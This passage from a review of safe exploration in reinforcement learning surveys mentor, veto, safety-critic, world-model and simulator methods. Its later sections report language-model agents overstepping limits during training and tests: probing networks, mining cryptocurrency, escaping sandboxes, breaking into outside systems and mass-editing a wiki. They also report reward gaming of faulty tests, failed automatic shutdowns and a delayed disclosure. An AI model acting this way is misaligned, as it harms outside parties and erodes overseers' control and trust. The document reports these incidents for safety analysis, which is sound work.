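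Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor at random times to update the weights. In each round it picks a policy according to the weights. It then finds the most similar past input for which the mentor chose the action that policy recommends. If that input is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

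A year later, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents that also seek reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same place but then acts independently, so the comparison includes the full loss from a trap that only the agent falls into. In this respect, the guarantee is stronger than Mentee's. But it only ensures that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, while Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward.

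The proof divides regret into regret from reaching worse states than the mentor and regret from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. The earlier safety result covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can limit the first part by choosing a definition that captures drifting into worse states.

When describing a state takes many numbers, or dimensions, regret and the number of questions both grow almost as fast as the number of steps. The table shows roughly the share of steps on which the bound allows a question. It leaves out constant factors and logarithms, so the trend matters more than the exact figures.

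| Dimensions | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With 100 dimensions, the guarantee allows the agent to ask for help almost all the time, even over a billion steps. The agent must also measure without error how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

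### A person who can veto

A person can also let the agent choose and step in only when it is about to do something unacceptable, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari video games. A person watched every frame and the action the agent was about to take. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on about 20,000 labelled frames to imitate the person. The Blocker then permanently replaced the person.

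The researchers chose what to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The person could prevent all of these at the last moment without needing to be good at the games.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight reduced that to zero in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death every 10,000 frames.

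An earlier version of the Blocker had failed in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level, where it could score more than on the second. Because the agent explored at random, it was in effect searching for the Blocker's mistakes, and after 16 million frames it found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not stop this, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

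The Blocker also had to stay on permanently. Agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but had no Blocker never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting how bad catastrophes were and having to cause one now and then to relearn it.

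They estimate the cost of supervision as

time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. The untrained agent attempted one every 166 frames, so at 0.8 seconds of human time per frame, collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one every 100,000 frames. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safer agent can therefore need more supervision, because it provides examples less often.

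Harder games would require even more human labor. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off a ledge, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames, and concluded that their method would not scale to such games.

Researchers have suggested that an agent could look for catastrophes on purpose while a person is there to block them. The person could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations. But the program that calls the person back must never miss a new danger, so it needs a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations.

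Robotics researchers have since found more uses for human intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that stores people's corrections as training data and another that assigns a negative reward when a person steps in. Most such methods still need an operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these tasks to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps a person as a backup.

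### Learning the limit from comparisons

Some safety limits are hard to write down or demonstrate. A passenger may be unable to define reckless driving but can still say which of two trips was worse. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from labels that indicate which of two runs is preferable and whether each run was safe. A safe run should have a learned total cost of zero or less.

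Such methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers run 1 to run 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

If run 1 costs 2 less than run 2, for example, this probability is 88%.

The model learns which runs are worse but can estimate wrongly how much worse they are. Suppose the budget is an average cost of 20 per run. If nine runs cost 10 each and one costs 200, the average is 29, which is over budget. A model could rank all ten runs correctly and classify the last one as unsafe, yet estimate its cost at only 40. The estimated average would then be 13, so the agent would treat its policy as safe. Very costly runs are common in practice because one accident often leads to more. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be near others.

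Li and colleagues correct for this with a "dead zone". During training, they push the estimated cost of each unsafe run above a positive margin δ, not just above zero, which raises the estimates for the worst runs. The table shows their results on two simulated navigation tasks, where cost is the number of collisions.

| Method | Goal: reward | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Button: reward | Button: cost (limit 40) |
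|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Standard preference model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
| Safe-or-unsafe costs only | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

The dead zone kept the cost within the limit on both tasks with little loss of reward. The margin needs tuning, since a large one makes the agent too cautious. New labels during training also helped. Without them, the cost on the Goal task was 22.7, over the limit. The method assumes feedback free of mistakes and contradictions, which real people are unlikely to give.

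This approach helps define what is unsafe, but it doesn't by itself make learning safe. The limit applies only to average cost, and a person can label a run unsafe only after it has happened. Unless the bad runs come from a simulator or old records, the agent still has to produce them.

### What a person can miss

People often avoid dangers that they would not recognise, which Cohen and colleagues use as an argument for mentors over vetoes. A mentor may never take a complicated and unfamiliar series of actions because it never occurs to them, but they might not see the danger if an agent started to carry it out. Suppose a plant operator always opens five valves in the usual order, and one strange order would cause an explosion. Someone approving the valves one at a time might allow that order because each step looks harmless.

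If the person can reliably recognise danger, Cohen and colleagues prefer the veto, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. With a mentor, protection against the strange order depends on what the agent does when it acts alone. Mentee could still choose that order if it expected a high reward. Kosoy's agent would delegate to the advisor, as long as the state included which valves were already open and some hypothesis the agent hadn't ruled out implied that the advisor would never open the next one.

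The same rule can make an agent too cautious. Suppose B is harmless and gives twice as much reward as A, but the advisor is afraid of it and never takes it. This breaks Kosoy's second condition. The agent would wrongly conclude that B is a trap and lose half the available reward forever. The advisor meets the condition if it takes the best action even very rarely, but the agent must then delegate far more often. If there are only a few actions and the advisor takes the best one once in 10,000 times instead of once in ten, the bound on delegations grows more than a hundredfold.

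A careless mentor is a problem too. Kosoy's guarantee assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but guarantee only that the agent will be almost as safe as that mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have about the same chance. For high-stakes uses, they advise finding a mentor who is almost always safe, and perhaps giving up on the application if there isn't one.

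Even a good mentor may not be available in time. Saunders and colleagues note that a person cannot veto actions in a task that moves too fast. In some slower tasks, the agent could hold back a doubtful action until someone has reviewed it, but a car on a motorway can't wait. Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution without a mentor, from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. They compare this to someone becoming more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their current model cannot represent this because its agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

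## How far knowledge of danger generalises from limited data

If agents could generalise well about danger, a few bad experiences or examples from people would make most unsafe trials unnecessary. Otherwise, they have to encounter each new danger before they can avoid it, or ask someone who already knows about it.

How well an agent generalises depends partly on how far a new situation lies from its data. Suppose a self-driving car has data on braking on wet roads at 40 and 60 km/h. It can estimate its braking distance on a wet road at 50 km/h by interpolating between the two speeds, but ice lies outside the range of its data, and the data from wet roads may be badly misleading there.

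### Learning to predict failure

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, which they call a safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action in a given state will lead to failure later. The agent's only information about danger is a signal that it has failed, for example when a walking robot falls over.

They deliberately make the estimates too high. Ordinary training reduces the gap between the network's estimates and what happened. Their version also reduces this quantity:

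α × (average estimate for recorded actions − average estimate for actions the current policy would take)

Training therefore lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises that of the actions the policy now prefers. The two effects roughly cancel if the policy prefers actions that are common in the data, but if it starts to favour an action with few records, the estimated risk of that action goes up. The constant α sets the strength of this effect.

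Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and compares the estimated risk with a limit:

limit = (1 − γ) × (χ − V)

Here χ is the probability of failure per episode that the designer accepts, V is the failure rate in the previous round of training, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, χ is 3% and V is 1%, the limit is 0.0002. If an action's estimated risk is above the limit, the agent draws another. After 100 unsuccessful draws, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. If V is higher than χ, the limit is negative and no action can meet it, so the agent always takes the drawn action with the lowest estimate.

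In simulated tasks such as driving through a maze with traps and pushing a block without toppling it, this method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. But even with χ set to 0, agents failed quite a few times early in training, when the network's estimates were still poor. The failure rate fell after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues consider zero failures impossible for an agent that learns about danger only by failing.

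An agent can do better if it can measure how close it is to failing. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, studied physical systems with such measurements, like the temperature in a data centre or a robot's distance from a wall. They trained a small network to predict how an action changes the measurement over one step:

predicted value = c + w · a

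Here c is the current value, a is the action, and w is the network's estimate of how strongly the action affects the value in the current state. If the predicted value is above the limit C, a "safety layer" makes the smallest change to the action that brings the value down to the limit:

new action = a − w × (c + w · a − C) / (w · w)

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and w, the change in position per unit of velocity, is 0.1. The policy chooses a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The safety layer reduces the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball to exactly 0.9.

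Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. They then trained an agent with the safety layer ten times per task, and it never broke a constraint. Agents that received a penalty for going near the boundary broke constraints in a significant share of episodes.

This count of zero excludes the data collection, when an object moving at random could cross the boundary and end the episode. In a real plant, operators could set a cautious limit at which a backup controller takes over, so the data would contain near misses but no damage. The simulated tasks also had some margin. The safety layer tried to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, inside the real boundaries at 0 and 1.

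Varied data mattered more than how accurately the network predicted that data. When Dalal and colleagues kept one random action for a whole episode instead of choosing a new one at each step, the network predicted its own data better, but the safety layer worked less well. The network also predicts only one step ahead, so Dalal and colleagues limit the method to systems where adjusting one or a few actions is enough to avoid danger. This excludes a gas turbine whose humming grows faster than the controller can cut the fuel.

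### New environments of a familiar kind

These agents learned about danger in the same environment where they had to avoid it. A harder test is to train an agent in several environments and then put it in new ones, with no further learning. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) did this with small grid mazes where the agent has to reach a goal without moving into lava. The agents used DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action. Even after training on 1,000 mazes, they could perform perfectly in those mazes and still move into lava in new ones.

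The new mazes came from the same distribution as the training mazes, so the agents failed where generalising should be easiest. A policy can succeed in every training maze by learning the right moves for those mazes, without learning that lava is dangerous.

Two changes reduced the number of catastrophes without reducing the number of mazes solved:

- The researchers trained nine networks in place of one and averaged their values for each action. Suppose eight networks give a move into lava a value of −0.8, and the ninth wrongly gives it 0.9. The average is about −0.6, so the agent avoids the move. An agent that used only the ninth network might have made it.
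- They also trained a blocker, as in the Atari experiments. It stopped any action with a predicted probability of catastrophe above 50%.

Averaging did not help much in CoinRun, a video game in which the character can jump into lava. OATML (2019), an Oxford research group, trained five agents on between 10 and 200 levels and combined their choices. The group suggests that averaging makes the combined agent's actions inconsistent over time. A jump can take about five steps to land, and the agent cannot change direction in the air. If three agents favour jumping early and two favour jumping late, the combined agent may start one plan and continue with another. This makes no difference in the mazes, where each move takes effect at once.

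*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents CARL, an agent that continues to learn when it moves to a new environment. CARL first trains in a variety of simulated environments, where failure is harmless. It learns a model of what its actions can lead to, including how uncertain the outcomes are and which states are catastrophic. In the new environment, it avoids any plan that could end in catastrophe according to this model. On tasks that included driving a car and handling objects with a robot arm, CARL earned more reward and failed less often than other adaptation methods. Because CARL learns about danger from failures in simulation, this works only if failures in the new environment resemble the simulated ones.

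### Judging imagined trajectories

A person can recognise a dangerous situation without being in it, for example from a drawing. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used this idea in a method called ReQueST, in which the agent learns what is unsafe from situations that never happened:

1. A network learns a world model from recorded behaviour. The world model predicts what the agent would observe after each action.
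2. A program uses the world model to create imagined trajectories. Some contain situations that the current estimate of the reward rates very highly or very poorly. Others contain situations that are unlike earlier ones or that the estimate is unsure about.
3. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a second network learns to predict these labels.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the person is satisfied. The agent then plans its actions with the two networks.

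One test of ReQueST used a flat map with a goal in the lower left corner and a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent started near the goal and hardly ever reached the trap. In the test, it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only about states the agent had visited learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

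The test favoured ReQueST in several ways. A program with access to the right answers supplied the labels, so they contained no human mistakes. ReQueST could also request labels for any position on the map, even one that the agent could not have reached from its starting point. The method did not learn the task when the imagined trajectories had to follow realistic movements, although in a car-racing game realistic trajectories worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that a person may struggle to interpret and label situations unlike any the agent would normally meet. The world model also learned from random actions, which could themselves be unsafe.

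Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, removed some of these advantages. Their agent has to find and eat three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge, and it observes the arena only as images. Human contractors provided all the data. Some first explored the arena while trying to avoid the edge, which produced the data for the world model. Others then watched video clips generated by that model and drew a curve showing how good or bad each moment was.

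| Data from people | Amount | Contractors | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration for the world model | 15,000 trajectories | 20 | 160 hours |
| Judgements, first round | 500 curves | 1 | 8 hours |
| Judgements, second round | 200 curves | 1 | 2 hours |

The agent imagines 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carries out the first 50 actions of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again. On average it ate two of the three apples. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but only learned to avoid the edge after falling off it more than 900 times. It received a penalty of 1 for each fall. When Rahtz and colleagues raised the penalty to 5 or 10, the ordinary agent did not learn the task.

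ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than the ordinary agent, and all of ReQueST's were mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every trajectory that contained a fall, trained a new world model and collected new judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as the first, so it had learned to avoid falls without any examples of them in its data.

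This is good evidence that an agent can learn about a danger without anyone experiencing it during training. However, the agent learned the danger from the contractors, who knew what happens at an edge and gave low ratings to positions near it. Most of the human effort went into the world model rather than the judgements. With about 250 curves the agent did nearly as well as with all 700, whereas the world model's predictions kept improving gradually with more data.

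Rahtz and colleagues point out that a situation can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly, as when a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor opens its grip. One remedy would be to collect data with plastic cups and hope that the world model generalises to porcelain. The model would have to predict that porcelain breaks from data in which nothing broke, unless the people who judged the trajectories supplied that knowledge.

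### From the simulator to the real machine

An agent can also learn about danger by failing in a simulator, which provides almost unlimited data. But the simulated machine differs slightly from the real one, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap. A common way to deal with it is domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weight and other physical properties. The real machine should then behave like one of these versions or a mixture of them.

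A policy can be within its safety limit on average across these simulators and still exceed it in reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. The agent chooses once between two actions, each of which can lead to a state that gives a reward but also has a safety cost. The probability of reaching that state must be at most 60%.

| Action | Probability in every simulator | Probability in reality |
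|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 70% |
| Second | 50% | 60% |

The agent learns to take the first action, because it earns more reward and stays within the limit in every simulator. In reality the first action breaks the limit, and only the second is safe. The simulators are wrong by just ten percentage points, and the same failure can happen with a much smaller error.

Errors also accumulate over a long run. As and colleagues show that

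real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average error per step

The error is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of an action, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L is a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the expected future cost changes between states. If γ is 0.99 and L is 1, the error is multiplied by 99, so an average error of 0.01 per step can add almost 1 to the total cost.

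The designer cannot calculate the error without data from the real machine, so SPiDR instead measures how much the predictions of several versions of the simulator differ. For each action, it runs every version for one step, calculates the variance of the predicted next states, and adds this variance, multiplied by a constant, to the cost of the action. Suppose four simulators predict that a car taking a bend will slide sideways by 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 metres. The variance is 0.04, so with a constant of 5 the bend has an extra cost of 0.2. On a straight road where all four predictions are the same, the extra cost is zero. The agent therefore learns to stay within its budget by avoiding manoeuvres for which the simulators predict different outcomes.

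As and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Each policy learned only in simulation, then ran five times on the car and ten times on the robot. SPiDR kept within the limit in both simulation and reality, while domain randomisation kept within it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the four-legged robot, SPiDR completed all of its trials, while RAMU, an earlier method designed to withstand modelling errors, completed 12% and fell in the rest.

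The robot earned about as much reward with SPiDR as with domain randomisation. The car did better with SPiDR because driving more slowly kept it from overshooting the target. Such caution could reduce reward on other tasks, since the agent may avoid a high-reward manoeuvre that is safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. The results show that knowledge of danger can transfer to a real machine with no unsafe trials on it, at least on two tasks where engineers already had good simulators.

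The guarantee requires the real machine to behave similarly to the simulated ones, and the simulators' predictions to vary at least a little. If the simulators all leave out the same effect, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the added penalty will be too small. In a simulated version of the race car task, SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit when the simulators left out some of the physics. This is probably because their predictions differ for fast driving anyway, so the car avoids it. A designer could not count on this for an effect that appears only in conditions where the predictions match.

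### Beyond the range of the training data

People with diabetes respond differently to insulin because of traits that are hidden from the program recommending their doses. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients and tested them on new ones. They did this for three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups, making 72 combinations in all. Policies that kept blood glucose within limits for the training patients often failed to do so for new patients, across algorithms, treatments and age groups.

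These algorithms learn a policy that satisfies the constraint on average for the training patients, but they do not learn to notice when a new patient is different. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a shield, which predicts the patient's glucose over the next few hours for several possible doses and meals and makes the agent less likely to choose those it predicts would lead to dangerous levels.

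The predictor can adapt to a new patient without retraining. It has learned several typical patterns of how glucose responds to insulin and food, and it combines them using the weights that best fit the patient's recent readings. Adding the shield to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, two of the algorithms that earlier studies tested in Safety Gym, increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14%.

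The readings the predictor needs can come from days when nothing goes wrong. So the shield learns what is dangerous for a new patient from safe data and from patterns found in other patients. This works if the new patient resembles some mixture of those patterns, and less well otherwise.

The shield also has a gap around 70 mg/dL, the level below which glucose is unsafe. Kwon and colleagues turn off the predictions between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small amounts of noise there made the shield overreact and keep recommending sugar. In this range the original policy acts alone, even though they added the shield because that policy failed on new patients. Below 60 mg/dL, doctors already know what to do, so a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates without using predictions.

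An agent can also face situations outside its training data when familiar things appear in greater numbers. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained groups of three simulated robots to move without colliding, then tested larger groups on a map of the same size. As the number of robots grew, every method it compared became less safe except its own, HMM. Although the individual robots and obstacles were unchanged, they interacted in more complicated ways than any in the training data.

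### Whether uncertainty gives a warning

An agent that could tell when it was outside its data would not need to generalise correctly everywhere, because it could stop, return to familiar ground or ask for help. A single network does not reliably signal when it is outside its data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two danger areas. The data contained no examples of the car entering one of these areas, and the model predicted that a car driving into it would suddenly appear somewhere safe.

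A safety filter replaces an action if the world model predicts danger. If the model wrongly predicts a familiar, safe scene, the filter would let a car drive straight into a dangerous area. Checking whether the predicted image looks unfamiliar would not catch this error, because the image looks familiar. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the step from the current state to the predicted one is reliable.

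To do this, they train several networks on the same data from different starting points. Where there are plenty of data, the networks learn to make similar predictions. Elsewhere, they tend to differ. The method then separates ignorance from chance:

ignorance = uncertainty of the combined prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions

For example, suppose five networks predict whether a tower of blocks will fall. If each gives a probability of 50%, the combined prediction is as uncertain as the individual ones, so the difference in uncertainty is zero. If two networks give a probability of 100% and three give 0%, only the combined prediction is uncertain, and the difference is about 0.67 on the scale that Seo and colleagues use, where the maximum for two outcomes is about 0.69. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the second case but not in the first, where all five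 networks predict that the outcome depends on chance.

The filter treats any step as a failure if too little is known about it, and plans ahead to avoid such steps just as it avoids known dangers. Seo and colleagues tested it on three camera-based tasks in simulation and with a real robot arm. In one, a person used the arm to play Jenga, where the tower can fall in far more ways than any data could cover. The filter detected possible danger early and steered the robot back to familiar actions.

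The filter's limit on ignorance is set using recorded behaviour kept out of training, for example so that 95% of familiar steps fall below it. This controls how often the filter raises a false alarm, but gives no guarantee about how many unfamiliar dangers it will miss. Measuring that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar dangers, which nobody has.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) sets the level of caution while the robot is running. Its filter compares what the world model predicted with what the robot then observed. Larger errors make the filter consider a wider range of possible states, and it judges safety by the worst of them. This should work well when conditions change gradually, for example as a robot's tyres wear down. It gives less protection against a sudden change, because the filter becomes more cautious only after the predictions start to fail.

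A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In the CoinRun experiments, OATML tested whether disagreement between the five agents could predict a catastrophe. With 10 training levels, disagreement improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less over ten steps, and less with 200 training levels. But a character about to land in lava has already been in the air for several steps and can't change direction, so a person warned one step ahead couldn't prevent the landing.

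Networks trained on the same data can also all generalise in the same wrong way if the data leave out something that matters. If every smooth patch in a rover's data was rock, its networks might all predict that smooth ground is safe, even when it is deep sand. Measuring disagreement between networks reduces the risk of overconfidence, but it cannot guarantee that the agent detects every unfamiliar situation.

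Treating everything unfamiliar as unsafe also limits an agent's exploration. A robot with Seo and colleagues' filter stays where it has good data, so it never collects the data that would show which unfamiliar actions are harmless. To explore further, it needs a reason to accept a particular unfamiliar action, such as an assumption that safety changes smoothly or a judgement from someone who knows the danger.

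## Whether language-model agents still need trial

A large language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, so it starts with many judgements from people who know the danger. The text includes safety manuals, accident reports and posts by people who deleted the wrong folder. A current model can explain why a cleaning robot should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, without ever having tried it. Developers turn these models into agents by letting them run commands, edit files and browse the web, and then train them further by reinforcement learning. Unlike the simulated rovers, which began with no data on the slopes around them, a language-model agent begins with some knowledge of nearly every danger that people have written about, so it might seem to need little trial.

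Models learn general facts from text, though, and many dangers depend on local ones. A model can know that deleting a folder is permanent unless there is a backup, but it can't know from its training text whether this folder on this computer has one. Until the agent checks, it can't distinguish a world with a backup from a world without one, as in the two-world problem. Prior knowledge still helps a lot, because the agent knows what to check and checking is usually safe. An agent without that knowledge would have to run a dangerous experiment instead.

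### Exploring by repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning gives a language-model agent the same task many times. *Let It Flow* (2025), in which a team at Alibaba describes how it built an agent called ROME, divides the process into three stages:

1. In the rollout stage, the agent takes an action, observes the result and continues until the attempt ends.
2. In the reward stage, a program scores the attempt, for example by running tests on the code that the agent has repaired.
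3. In the training stage, another program adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. The updated model then makes new attempts.

Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug 16 times and 4 attempts pass the tests. A common method gives each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the average of 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the 4 successes more likely and those in the 12 failures less likely.

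A language model explores because it picks its actions at random according to the probabilities it has learned. An epsilon-greedy agent sometimes takes an arbitrary action, whereas a language model mostly tries things that a person might try. This avoids many useless attempts, but it also changes which accidents are likely. A rover that moves at random can fall into a crater, but it will never find a way to mine cryptocurrency. A language model can find one because people have published instructions.

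Training also involves so many attempts that rare actions occur. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who watches 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing that happen. A million attempts would contain about ten cases. ROME learned from more than a million recorded attempts, though not all of them came from reinforcement learning.

The score reflects only what the tests measure. If one of the four successful attempts also copied a private file to a public website, it would still get +0.75. A method that credits the whole attempt would then make both the repair and the copying slightly more likely. *Let It Flow* warns of a related problem, in which faulty tests reward bad solutions and the agent learns to exploit the tests instead of solving the task.

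### A simulator made of real computers

Developers normally run these attempts in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with their own files and limited network access. The system behind ROME can run tens of thousands of them at once. If the agent crashes a program or damages files, the failure stays inside one sandbox, and the developers can start a new one. For shopping tasks, the ROME team built an imitation online shop from real product catalogues, where the agent could practise placing orders. Other sandboxes imitated file systems and billing systems, with language models simulating the users.

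A sandbox therefore serves the same purpose for language-model agents as a simulator does for robots and cars. The agent can delete everything in it, see what happens and try again. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting agents explore freely in environments like this.

No command in a driving simulator can move a real car, but a sandbox runs on a real computer, often connected to others, and only the barriers around it limit the harm an agent's commands can do. If those barriers have a gap, the commands can affect systems outside the sandbox, even though everything the agent has observed so far may look exactly as it would in a closed one. The claim that the sandbox is closed is outside knowledge, like the limit on how fast the ground can steepen, and the guarantee fails if the designer is wrong about it.

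### When training reached outside

A firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the ROME team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first mistakenly suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the violations kept returning, it compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one instance, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them.

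*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The evidence fits rare accidents of exploration about as well. If training had been rewarding the violations, they should have become more frequent, but they came and went with no clear pattern. Ignorance is a poor explanation in either case, because a model that can set up a mining program was trained on text about mining, presumably including objections to doing it on other people's machines.

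Afterwards, the team drew up requirements for a safe agent, one of which forbids irreversible operations without explicit authorisation. It also built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job in which the agent can take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team then produced safe solutions to these tasks for use in later training, so that the agent could learn from examples about a problem the developers had found through trial.

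OpenAI had a more public series of incidents in 2026. In July, one of its research models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during a test of hacking ability, not during training, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). But OpenAI used similar environments for such tests and for training.

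According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and redesigning its barriers so that no single failure would let a model reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain capability. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false; otherwise they should pause the activity.

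A month later, on 20 September, another model reached the public internet during training. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the research model was training on search tasks with an offline copy of the web. While working on a research question, it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

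A question to a chatbot is a minor harm, but OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October. It had argued that the training was safe, assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch this one, but the first assumption was false, and nobody could say what else a model might reach through the same gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document such safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model.

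OpenAI set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the company now trains frontier models with no internet connection, behind several separate barriers, which teams of its strongest models keep testing for gaps. OpenAI monitors everything frontier models produce in its research systems. A central control can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

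OpenAI is strictest at the research stage partly because the models have not finished their safety training. Research can also involve more agents than ordinary use does. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Nobody reviews each action. If 10,000 agents each acted once every ten seconds, a person with a veto would have to judge 1,000 actions per second. The human oversight that worked for Atari games is impossible here, so the barriers and automatic monitors have to replace it.

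There are probably more cases than are publicly known, because outsiders depend largely on developers to report them. In early September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* (2026). That figure includes activity outside training.

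### Recognising a step that cannot be undone

In these incidents, agents did things they probably had enough information to avoid. Experiments can test this more cleanly by checking whether an agent that breaks a rule understood it.

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built 60 small worlds in which reading a record can be irreversible. The agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it has read stays true. For example, if it reads a log showing that a letter was posted, it can no longer stop someone from posting it. An exact solver computes the best way to play each world, so it is certain which readings are mistakes.

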